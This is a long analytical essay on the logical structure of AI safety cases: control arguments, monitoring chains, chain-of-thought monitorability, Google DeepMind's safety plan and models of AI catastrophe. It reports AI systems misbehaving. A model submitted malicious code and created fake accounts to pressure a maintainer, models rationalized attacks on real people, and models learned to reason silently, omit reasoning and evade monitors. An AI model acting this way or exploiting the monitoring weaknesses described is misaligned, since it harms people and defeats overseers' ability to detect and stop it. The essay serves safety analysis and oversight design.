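Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, it has to rely more on safeguards. It can then make a control argument, which is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned.

An incident in July 2026 shows why developers want this kind of argument. While the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models, some of them acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, argues more generally that although alignment has improved, models still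 occasionally misbehave, so developers also need ways to detect and halt misbehavior.

### An alternative outside, a conjunction inside

Let N stand for "the model would not try to do the harm". If N is false, the developer needs four other assumptions:

- **B**: the model's abilities stay within the bounds that the developer assumed.
- **D**: the tests of the safeguards were at least as demanding as real use.
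- **S**: the safeguards work in real use as they did in the tests.
- **R**: a person or an automatic system responds in time.

The whole argument is

N ∨ (B ∧ D ∧ S ∧ R).

Its breaking sets are {N, B}, {N, D}, {N, S} and {N, R}, so it has no single point of failure. But if the model does turn out to be misaligned, N is false and each of the other four becomes one. The control argument is a spare for the alignment argument, and it has no spare parts of its own. (Both also need the model's weights to be secure, as the 2024 frameworks point out.)

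The developer has to judge B, D, S and R on the supposition that N is false. The doubt in the whole argument is

P(the model would try) × P(control fails, given that it would try).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would try to get past its safeguards. The safeguards fail 5% of the time in everyday use with a cooperative model, but would fail 40% of the time against a model looking for a way through. The chance that the model would try and succeed is then 10% × 40%, or 4%. Using the everyday failure rate would give only 0.5%. Months of smooth operation provide very little evidence about the 40% rate, because a cooperative model never tries to get past the safeguards.

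This is why Clymer and colleagues want a red team to play an untrustworthy model and look for its best strategy. The red team has some advantages over a real model, since it knows private details of the safeguards, can try again after a failure, and can use AI assistance. Clymer and colleagues think these advantages may be enough against moderately capable systems. But a system whose work people can no longer reliably check might devise plans that no red team had considered, which would make D very hard to defend.

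A control argument still requires some trust. The monitor is often another AI model, and Clymer and colleagues note that the developer needs a separate trustworthiness argument to show that it is reliable. If the developer trained the agent and the monitor in much the same way, whatever made the agent misaligned may have affected the monitor too, so S is most doubtful when N is false. A much weaker model or ordinary software would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to show that it can follow what a stronger agent is doing.

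### Monitoring as a chain

Monitoring can prevent harm, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. For this to work, four things have to happen in order:

1. The harmful behaviour leaves a trace.
2. The monitor sees the trace.
3. The monitor flags it.
4. Someone acts in time.

If each of the four steps has a 0.95 chance of succeeding once the steps before it have succeeded, the probability that all four succeed is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. For that probability to reach 0.95, each step would need a chance of about 0.987.

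Whether a model leaves evidence of harmful behaviour depends on the kind of harm. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, lists four places to look for evidence: a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. A model that steals a file leaves a record of the action, but one that deliberately does bad research may leave nothing to detect.

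A monitor can also miss a clear trace because nobody has switched it on, a weakness that tests of its accuracy would not reveal. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of the agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

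Then the monitor has to recognize an attack when it sees one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor reading this reasoning would find both the attack and an excuse for it, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such excuses could make monitoring more difficult.

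The last step is to stop the model in time. OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Those 35 seconds don't include the time somebody needs to read the alert, understand it and decide to give the instruction. OpenAI also halts training work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay for that one event.

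AISI changed the same part of the chain after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: monitoring tests in real time, tightening control over internet access, and rethinking the design of the tests. Real-time monitoring matters because staff who read a log the next day can investigate an incident but can't stop it. Tighter control over internet access helps even if all four steps of the monitoring chain fail, because a blocked connection still stops the agent.

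### What a second monitor adds

Developers often add a second monitor when the first is unreliable. How much this helps depends on which steps the second monitor duplicates. The table assumes that every step has a 0.95 chance of success and that the duplicated steps fail independently.

| Steps that the second monitor duplicates | Chance that the harm is stopped |
|---|---|
| none (one monitor only) | 0.81 |
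| flagging | 0.86 |
| seeing and flagging | 0.89 |
| leaving a trace, seeing and flagging | 0.93 |
| all four, including a separate response | 0.97 |

Having two AI models read the same log duplicates only the flagging. Even if one of them always flagged what it saw, the overall chance would stay below 0.86, because the harm might leave nothing in the log, the log might be incomplete, or the staff might be too slow. Keeping one monitor and raising the chance of a timely response from 0.95 to 0.99 would give 0.85, almost the same benefit. The 0.86 also assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but models from different companies often make related ones.

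A second layer can even lower the chance of catching an attack. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behaviour, an investigating agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response. If each layer in a system of this kind examined only what the previous layer passed on, the layers would form a longer chain, and any one of them could wrongly dismiss a real attack. With two such reviewers, the chance of stopping the harm would fall from 0.81 to 0.77.

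A second reviewer can still be worth adding, because although it makes flagging less reliable, it helps staff respond to real attacks by reducing false alarms. If a monitor checks a million harmless actions a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, staff get 10,000 false alarms. A second reviewer that dismisses 99% of these leaves 100. If staff facing 10,000 false alarms a day would respond in time to only half of real attacks, the chain would hold with probability 0.43 without the second reviewer, compared with 0.77 with it.

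### Whether hard tasks require visible reasoning

Most current frontier models write out their reasoning, which researchers call the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may find a harmful plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

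A control argument has to assume that any task difficult enough to be dangerous requires reasoning that the model can't do silently. Assuming only that the model writes down its plans isn't enough, because a misaligned model would have a reason to leave out the incriminating part. The stronger assumption has a technical basis, because in many designs a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each piece of text. For a long plan, it has to use its own writing as working memory, so it couldn't carry out the plan if it stopped writing.

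The developer has to show only that the model can't do dangerous reasoning without writing it in its chain of thought. This is an inability argument inside a control argument, and better models could undermine it, as they could any other inability argument. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that the chain of thought doesn't have to be a complete and accurate record of how the model reached its answer. The model may reason silently about harmless things.

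Davies and Bearman divide the monitoring of written reasoning into five conditions:

- The text exists and is necessary for complex reasoning.
- People can read it.
- It reflects the model's actual reasoning.
- The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
- Reading the text adds something to watching actions alone.

They call this a chain, but a monitor could catch every harmful plan without meeting the last condition, which concerns the monitor's role in the larger argument. If a monitor of actions would have caught the same plans, reading the reasoning may confirm what that monitor found, but it isn't a second line of defence.

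Measurements cover only some of the assumptions in a control argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores. One measures whether a person can follow a model's chain of thought, and the other measures whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed to solve a hard problem. The scores don't measure whether the model wrote something to mislead its reader. High scores are therefore good evidence that a cooperative model can be monitored, but weaker evidence that the misaligned model in a control argument can be.

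### The evidence from late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over what their reasoning contained. It called this good news, since a model that can't control the text will probably struggle to hide anything in it. But in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that its reasoning was substantially less useful to monitors. Davies and Bearman report that the model could do far more without writing any reasoning and had much more control over what it wrote. Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though it judged the reasoning still readable and informative.

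In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues studied models' ability to reason without written steps and their ability to control the steps they write. Models became better at reasoning without written steps with better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and with some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text produced by other models could both increase control over the written steps. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

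This is more troubling than a bad training habit, which a developer could give up, because predicting text well is the purpose of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the same link and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

AISI's results followed on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. The main findings, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), are that recent models solve considerably harder problems without written working and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. In simulated tests, they also more often went unnoticed by a monitor that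 read only their actions.

These tests have limits. The researchers explicitly told the models what to leave out, and the simulated environment where models most often escaped notice had weak protections. The results don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

It may be possible to deliberately reverse a loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored readable, informative reasoning in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The method also improved monitorability in models that hadn't been altered this way. The experts AISI interviewed for its May report disagree about whether such training would hold up in real use.

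Even if it does hold up, it changes the argument. The argument originally assumed that the model *has to* write its plans down. After this training, the developer can say that the model does so because it has learned to. That is a claim about the model's good behaviour, and a control argument is supposed to work without one. A developer who relies on it needs evidence that a misaligned model would keep writing its plans down when doing so was about to expose it.

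### Two monitors that weaken together

A monitor of a model's reasoning and a monitor of its actions both benefit from the assumption that the model needs to write out a complicated plan. If the model can plan silently, the reasoning monitor has less to read, and the model can also prepare actions that look ordinary. A developer may nevertheless count the monitors as two lines of argument, because they check different things and either could catch an attack.

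To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that each monitor catches 90% of attacks if the assumption is true. If it is false, the reasoning monitor catches 20% and the action monitor catches 60%. Within each case, the two monitors' mistakes are independent.

| Confidence that the model needs to write out its plan | Chance that at least one monitor catches the attack |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
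| 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 0% | 68% |

At 50% confidence, the reasoning monitor catches 55% of attacks on average and the action monitor catches 75%. An assessor who treated the monitors as independent would multiply their miss rates, 45% and 25%, and conclude that both miss about 11% of attacks. The correct figure is 16.5%, because both monitors perform worst in the same circumstances.

The two lines become even less independent if one AI model reads both the actions and the reasoning, as Taylor and colleagues say some monitors do. The extra information usually helps, but a persuasive excuse in the reasoning could lead the monitor to approve an action that it would have flagged if it had seen only the action. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report how well a monitor does with actions only, with reasoning only and with both, and to include cases where the reasoning is biased.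 Keeping one monitor that never sees the reasoning would preserve some independence, but that monitor would be weaker.

Other replacements are not ready. In September, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argued that OpenAI had no promising backup and did not use other methods that look inside a model. The second point is out of date, because by the end of October OpenAI's list of layers began with probes of internal activity. The first has more support. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) said in December that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The experts in AISI's May report also disagreed about whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm.

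The alignment argument might compensate for weaker control. Mills (2026) observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If the chance that a model would attempt harm halves while the chance that control fails doubles, their product, the risk of harm, stays the same. However, developers also read a model's reasoning to check whether it behaved well in a test for the right reasons or because it recognized the test. As that reasoning becomes less informative, they have less evidence that the chance of attempted harm has halved.

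### When imperfect layers are worth having

Defenders of reasoning monitors don't claim that the monitors catch everything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) accepts that monitoring, like every known method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour, and recommends using it alongside other methods. AISI's May report, based on 25 interviews, found that existing techniques largely work well on current systems and that developers could still gain from applying them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a mixture of alignment, isolated environments, blocking and monitoring.

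If there is a 5% chance that a model will attempt some serious harm, and the attempt would succeed without monitoring, a monitoring chain that works with probability 0.81 reduces the risk to just under 1%. That may be far too high for a safety case that rests on monitoring alone, but it is not a good reason to turn the monitor off.

The benefit can be larger when a harm takes several steps. If a model has to get away with three separate acts, and the developer has an independent 81% chance of catching each, all three go unnoticed only about 0.6% of the time. If one act is enough, the risk depends on what the developer does after catching an attempt. The chance that an attempt goes unnoticed is 19% if the developer withdraws the model after the first catch, but 87% over ten attempts if the developer corrects the model and keeps using it.

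All of these figures assume that the monitor misses attacks by chance. They would be much too optimistic if the monitor always missed one kind of attack, because a capable model could choose that kind and use it three times. Clymer and colleagues make a similar distinction between isolated misbehaviour and misbehaviour with a common cause. A developer that expands a model's use in stages can notice isolated incidents becoming more frequent and stop in time, but misbehaviour with a common cause could be catastrophic without that warning.

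A developer can also use up the monitor's benefit by taking more risk. Suppose it trusts the monitor enough to give the model four times as much sensitive work. With 19% of attacks getting through, the total risk is still about a quarter lower than with the original amount of work and no monitor. If the monitor later weakens and half of the attacks get through, but the developer keeps giving the model the extra work, the risk is twice what it was at the start.

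Developers can also weaken a monitor by the way they use it. Besides the risk of grading a model's reasoning directly, Korbak and colleagues describe a subtler one. If developers use the monitor over many training runs to find and fix training tasks on which models cheat, they may gradually select for models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

These conditions can change quickly, so developers need to check them often. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and treats a full safety case as a goal. A check at each public release would probably come too late for an argument that depends on visible reasoning.

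## Arguments for whole safety strategies

A safety case concerns a particular system in a particular use. Developers also make plans for systems that don't exist yet, and the claim that such a plan will work rests on assumptions too. The evidence for that claim is usually weaker, because developers can't yet test the plan on those systems.

### Eight conditions in Google's plan

Google DeepMind's overall safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), lists four sources of severe harm: misuse, misalignment, innocent mistakes by AI systems, and structural risks, in which many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Its first line of defence against misalignment is to try to train a model that doesn't pursue bad goals. Its second is to use monitoring and computer security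 to limit the harm if the training fails.

In June 2026, Michael Dickens's *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* called Google's plan the best from any frontier AI company, but fragile. It lists eight conditions and argues that the whole plan fails if any of them is false.

| Dickens's condition | What Google's paper contains |
|---|---|
| Abilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps | an explicit assumption, but about jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort |
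| There is time to develop protections once new abilities appear | an expectation that there will be, if safety research speeds up too |
| Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous | an admission that thresholds are abstract and will change, and the use of safety margins |
| Tests bring out dangerous abilities | an open question about how much effort is enough, and a warning about sandbagging |
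| The AI that helps to align later AI is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned | a statement that only the first line of defence makes such help possible |
| Google spends enough computing power on alignment research | a remark that safety research may need more investment if AI mainly speeds up other research |
| AI that can solve alignment is not itself an existential threat | a hope that each generation will already be aligned when it works on the next |
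| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | an expectation that aligned AI will do this work better than people |

Google assumes "no large jumps" but not "a predictable pace", though Dickens treats the two as roughly the same. Shah and colleagues make no assumption about pace in calendar time because they think AI may speed up AI research. Progress could be smooth by their measure and still leave staff with weeks to respond instead of years, so the condition about having enough time is more doubtful than the one about jumps. *On Google's Safety Plan*, an independent commentary, doubts both. It points out that a model's abilities can grow smoothly while its behaviour changes suddenly, once a new strategy starts to work.

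The strategy depends less on the conditions about thresholds and tests than Dickens suggests. If Google sets a threshold too low, it wastes effort but doesn't reduce safety. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold, so a missed warning would not necessarily leave the model unprotected.

The last four conditions in the table matter only if Google relies on AI to align later AI, which researchers call *bootstrapping*. Dickens writes that the plan requires bootstrapping. Shah and colleagues say automating alignment research is a way to speed it up and not their primary aim, but they also say bootstrapping would be a key part of safety if anybody develops superintelligence. They leave superintelligence to future research and focus on AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

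The disagreement is mostly about the top claim. Dickens wants a path to aligned superintelligence, which Google itself says requires bootstrapping. A claim that Google can avoid severe harm from the next few generations of models depends much less on bootstrapping, although Shah and colleagues expect to need AI's help with safety research if progress accelerates. *On Google's Safety Plan* interprets the paper as Dickens does and calls bootstrapping the core of the plan.

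### What the second line of defence can't do

Dickens gives the two lines of defence as an example of a plan with some breadth. Let T stand for "training produces an aligned model" and C for "security and monitoring contain a misaligned one". To avoid severe harm from one generation of models, Google needs T ∨ C. But Shah and colleagues write that only T enables bootstrapping. A contained model might sabotage alignment research, which is hard to check, and it has no reason to do its best work. A plan that has to avoid harm now and also align the next generation therefore needs

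(T ∨ C) ∧ T,

which is logically the same as T. The second line of defence protects people from today's model, but it is no substitute for an aligned model when the time comes to build the next one. It could still help indirectly, by exposing a misaligned model in time for Google to train a better one.

This also weakens the alternatives Dickens finds within the condition about the AI helper. Dickens says Google has three ways to satisfy that condition, but the paper gives much less support for relying on a misaligned helper that people can catch or oversee.

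The two lines also share the assumption that *amplified oversight* will work. In this method, which Google hopes to use, AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, for instance by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. It would supply both the signal for training an aligned model and the most capable monitors. If it fails, both lines would be weaker, although limits on what a model can access would still work.

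Dickens says the plan has many more than eight conditions, and Shah and colleagues state several themselves. One is that developers will keep building AI with roughly the current methods. If those methods stop producing progress, much of Google's research will become less relevant, but much of the danger will also go away. If a different method replaces them, the danger remains and Google has to rethink its plan. Counting conditions doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

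If each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 43%. Without any assumption about how they are related, it could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. The true figure is probably above 43%, because some of the conditions tend to hold together. For example, Google is more likely to have time to respond if there are no sudden jumps.

### Whether Google has updated the plan

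Dickens wrote most of the article soon after Google's paper appeared, finished it a year later, and was not sure whether companies had changed their plans in the meantime. Google has not replaced its plan. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say the 2025 paper is still the best place to read their team's overall vision.

Google has updated part of its safety strategy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous abilities and responds to them. Google released version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. The latest version adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains and raises the security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls it an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own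 judgment, with little external accountability. The strategy therefore still requires people at Google to recognize which abilities are dangerous.

In June 2026, Google published a 35-page plan for treating its AI agents as possible rogue insiders, as Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reported. The plan strengthens the second line of defence but does little for bootstrapping, which still depends on the first.

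### Plans that rely on different conditions

Dickens wants companies to write "breadth-first" plans. Such a plan might include X, which works if A is true; Y, which works if B is true even when A is false; and Z, which works if C is true even when A and B are false. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one course of action works. Dickens also wants companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and governments to require plans for a list of possible futures, such as faster and slower progress. Dickens names a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher as the broadest plan so far. It considers four futures and the conditions for a good outcome in each.

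Dickens also wants breadth within each part of a plan, but thinks breadth at the top level matters most. Breadth at the top level helps most when a plan has a doubtful assumption that no backup within it can avoid. Suppose a plan has four steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, so the whole plan succeeds 66% of the time. Adding a second, separate plan of the same kind raises the chance of success to 88%, while adding a backup for every step raises it to 96%. Now suppose all four steps also depend on one further assumption with a 50% chance of being true. Backups for the steps then bring the total to only 48%, while a second plan that rests on a different 50% assumption brings it to 55%.

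Dickens suggests focusing on the paths to success with the fewest conditions, but concedes in a footnote that this is a rule of thumb. The relevant measure is the *joint probability*, the chance that all of a path's conditions are true. Eight independent conditions at 98% each give a joint probability of 85%, while two at 80% each give 64%.

Breadth also requires courses of action that do not interfere with each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that a measure against one bad scenario can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may reduce some dangers but can also concentrate power, and one remedy for concentrated power is to distribute AI more widely. A plan that includes both measures may not get the full benefit of either.

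### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply a disjunctive structure to the whole world. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two main ways, which gives four "survival stories":

- **technical plateau**: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful;
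- **cultural plateau**: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful;
- **alignment**: the goals of extremely powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity;
- **oversight**: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

"AI Survival Stories" treats its four stories of how humanity might survive AI as layers of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but humanity survives if any one layer holds. The paper considers a period of a few thousand years, and counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. To calculate the probability of destruction, it multiplies together the probability that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. It does this for several imaginary people with different estimates.

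| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each story, and their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of more than 6,500.

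A conditional chain doesn't require the layers to be independent, but its figures are hard to estimate. The strong optimist has to be 90% confident in oversight after learning that no scientific barrier kept AI from becoming powerful, that nobody managed to ban it, and that powerful systems have goals hostile to humanity. Most people who say "90%" probably aren't imagining that world. Suppose the moderate optimist's 50% was an estimate for each layer considered alone, and each failure is evidence that the next layer will fail too, so that the later figures should be 40%, 30% and 20%. The chance of destruction is then 17%, not 6%.

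Cappelen and colleagues first describe the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. If powerful AI systems compete with people for resources, they are less likely to be aligned and also harder to control. Limits on the reliability of any safety method also weaken both layers. Dung and Mai found that alignment methods can share failures, so the layers may provide less protection than their names suggest.

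Each layer also involves a long conjunction, because it lasts only if it works every year. If oversight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that small risks accumulate, and add that new AI abilities will sometimes get ahead of the safety methods meant for them. However, humanity doesn't strictly need any one layer to last the whole time. Oversight might protect people for a century, and a ban might protect them after that.

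Finally, strengthening one layer can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a later system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. On the cultural plateau fan's estimates, a technology that raised the chance of successful oversight from 10% to 20% but lowered the chance of a ban from 30% to 20% would raise the risk slightly, to 48.6%. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety researchers also work on "accident leveraging", or making it more likely that an accident leads to a ban. They admit that the downside of preventing accidents is hard to estimate, and don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen.

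### Six steps to catastrophe or many requirements for survival

Other writers estimate the risk by describing how catastrophe would happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. People become able to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
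4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, and arrives at about 5%, a figure raised to more than 10% in May 2022. A small change in the inputs can produce an increase of that size, since raising six premises from 61% to 68% each raises their product from about 5% to about 10%.

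In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) lists what has to go right to avoid ruin. The world must allow a cautious organization enough time, researchers must solve alignment, and the first organization to build AGI must handle it well. Soares breaks these three conditions into more than a dozen specific requirements, such as that managers can tell real alignment solutions from fake ones. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

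Soares does not get this figure by multiplying. The requirements are correlated, because a humanity competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. Soares says that however long the list gets, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance of being wrong about humanity's competence. Suppose there are 15 requirements, each with a 70% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all 15 is about 0.5%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be very competent and meets each requirement with 98% probability, while the overall chance of meeting each requirement stays at 70%. The chance of meeting all 15 is then 7.6%, about 16 times higher.

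### How the framing moves the estimate

An author can greatly change an estimate just by choosing what to list. The table shows the risk of catastrophe when each item on a list has an independent 80% chance of happening.

| Items on the list | If catastrophe needs all of them | If survival needs all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 12 | 7% | 93% |

Splitting the story of a catastrophe into more steps makes it look less likely. Adding requirements for survival makes catastrophe look more likely because, by De Morgan's laws, failing to meet any one of them is a route to disaster, here with a 20% chance. The estimates differ between rows even though the world may be the same in all of them.

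Authors go wrong when they give each new step or route to disaster the same probability as the existing ones. If an author splits a step that has an 80% chance into two, the probabilities of the two parts must multiply to 80%, which means about 89% each if they are equal. A new route to disaster should raise the total probability only by the chance that it happens and none of the others does. People find this difficult because they are reluctant to write down probabilities like 97%, and because it is easier to judge a step by itself than to judge it assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

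Calling something "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" doesn't settle how likely it is, though people often use the labels that way in debates about AI risk. A plan that needs ten things to go right has about a 90% chance of success if each has a 99% chance, and a catastrophe with ten possible causes is unlikely if each cause is rare enough. An author who chooses either framing also has to defend that choice.

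A disjunctive case for catastrophe must show that each listed failure would be enough by itself, even if everything else went well. The case therefore rests on a conjunction of claims, one for every item. Soares's list does not fully meet this standard. He concedes that the factors "aren't totally disjunctive", since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organization or poor coordination between countries. A commenter on the post, titotal, also objected that Soares assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith makes that a separate premise with its own probability. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's post, replied that human reasoning is so limited that advanced AI would far surpass it. His reply supports giving the premise a high probability, but the case still depends on it.

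An author who makes a conjunctive case for catastrophe has to show that every step is necessary. Carlsmith mostly avoids having to do this by estimating the risk of only one kind of catastrophe and noting that there are many other reasons to worry about AI. If Carlsmith's probabilities are right, the 5% estimate is therefore a minimum for the total risk. Readers who treat it as the total are assuming that there are no other routes to catastrophe.

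Both structures can also describe the same future. Suppose an AI project causes a catastrophe only if several things go wrong together, which has a 5% chance of happening. If developers run 20 such projects and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 64%. The risk is conjunctive within each project and disjunctive across projects, so a safety argument has to be clear about whether it covers one project or the whole series.

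## How a reviewer can find the structure of an argument

Authors often call their arguments layered or redundant, but a reviewer shouldn't take that on trust. The reviewer can look for the breaking sets directly, in seven steps:

1. Fix the top claim and the threshold it has to meet.
2. List the assumptions, including those that nobody stated.
3. Suppose that each assumption is false, and ask whether the argument still reaches the threshold.
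4. Do the same for each pair of assumptions.
5. Check that every line of argument the author calls sufficient reaches the threshold alone.
6. Trace each line back to the data, models, tests and people behind it.
7. Recalculate the result with and without independence.

In an invented example, a developer sells access to a chat model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. It has also added a prompt filter, which is a smaller AI model that screens what users write, and an output filter, which screens the chat model's answers before users see them. In tests, each of the three safeguards missed 5% of attempts at misuse. The developer multiplies the three miss rates and claims that only 0.0125% of attempts, or 1 in 8,000, get through.

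### The claim and its threshold

The claim "Our safeguards prevent misuse" is too vague to audit, because nobody can tell how many failures it allows. Suppose the developer agrees to a maximum failure rate of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 attempts. The claimed failure rate is one-eighth of that.

The reviewer also has to ask whether the threshold applies to attempts or to people. A person who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 0.0125% chance of success, has a 1.2% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could therefore meet a threshold of 0.1% of attempts and still be far from meeting a threshold of 0.1% of people. The rest of the example counts attempts.

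Published cases sometimes leave this step unfinished. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research, which affects how serious the case's gaps are. Barrett and colleagues did set a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for their invented robotics company, but they list the lack of any derivation for that number as an open problem.

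### Finding the unstated assumptions

The developer of the chat model states three assumptions, one for each safeguard: refusal training, the prompt filter and the output filter each miss no more than 5% of attempts. The reviewer adds four more:

- The three safeguards' misses are independent.
- The attempts in the tests resemble real ones.
- Every user reaches the model through all three safeguards.
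- Nobody steals the model's weights.

Multiplying the three miss rates is correct only if the misses are independent, so a reviewer can find that assumption from the arithmetic. To find other assumptions, the reviewer can ask at each step what else must be true for the reasons to be enough. Assurance 2.0 requires authors to write down the answer as a side claim. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case found that many of these side claims were missing, including claims that a list was complete or that its items did not interact.

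Drawing the system also helps. The same reviewers modeled an AI agent at work as 11 components, including its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests examined only the language model, so the other ten components are places to look for assumptions.

A reviewer can use the defeater checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* to look for faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage and cognitive biases. One item is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout an argument. For example, "uplift", the help an AI gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the claims below. Another item is circularity, for instance when evaluators design a test on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability being tested. A third is whether the assumptions of separate safety cases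 are compatible.

METR's assurance checklist is for facts that only the developer knows. METR sent it to Anthropic at the start of the 2025 review, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each assumption and explain the answer. The assumptions included:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability without removing it.
- The model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next.
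- Nobody had trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless.
- Anthropic had never seen the model sandbag, even in earlier versions during training.
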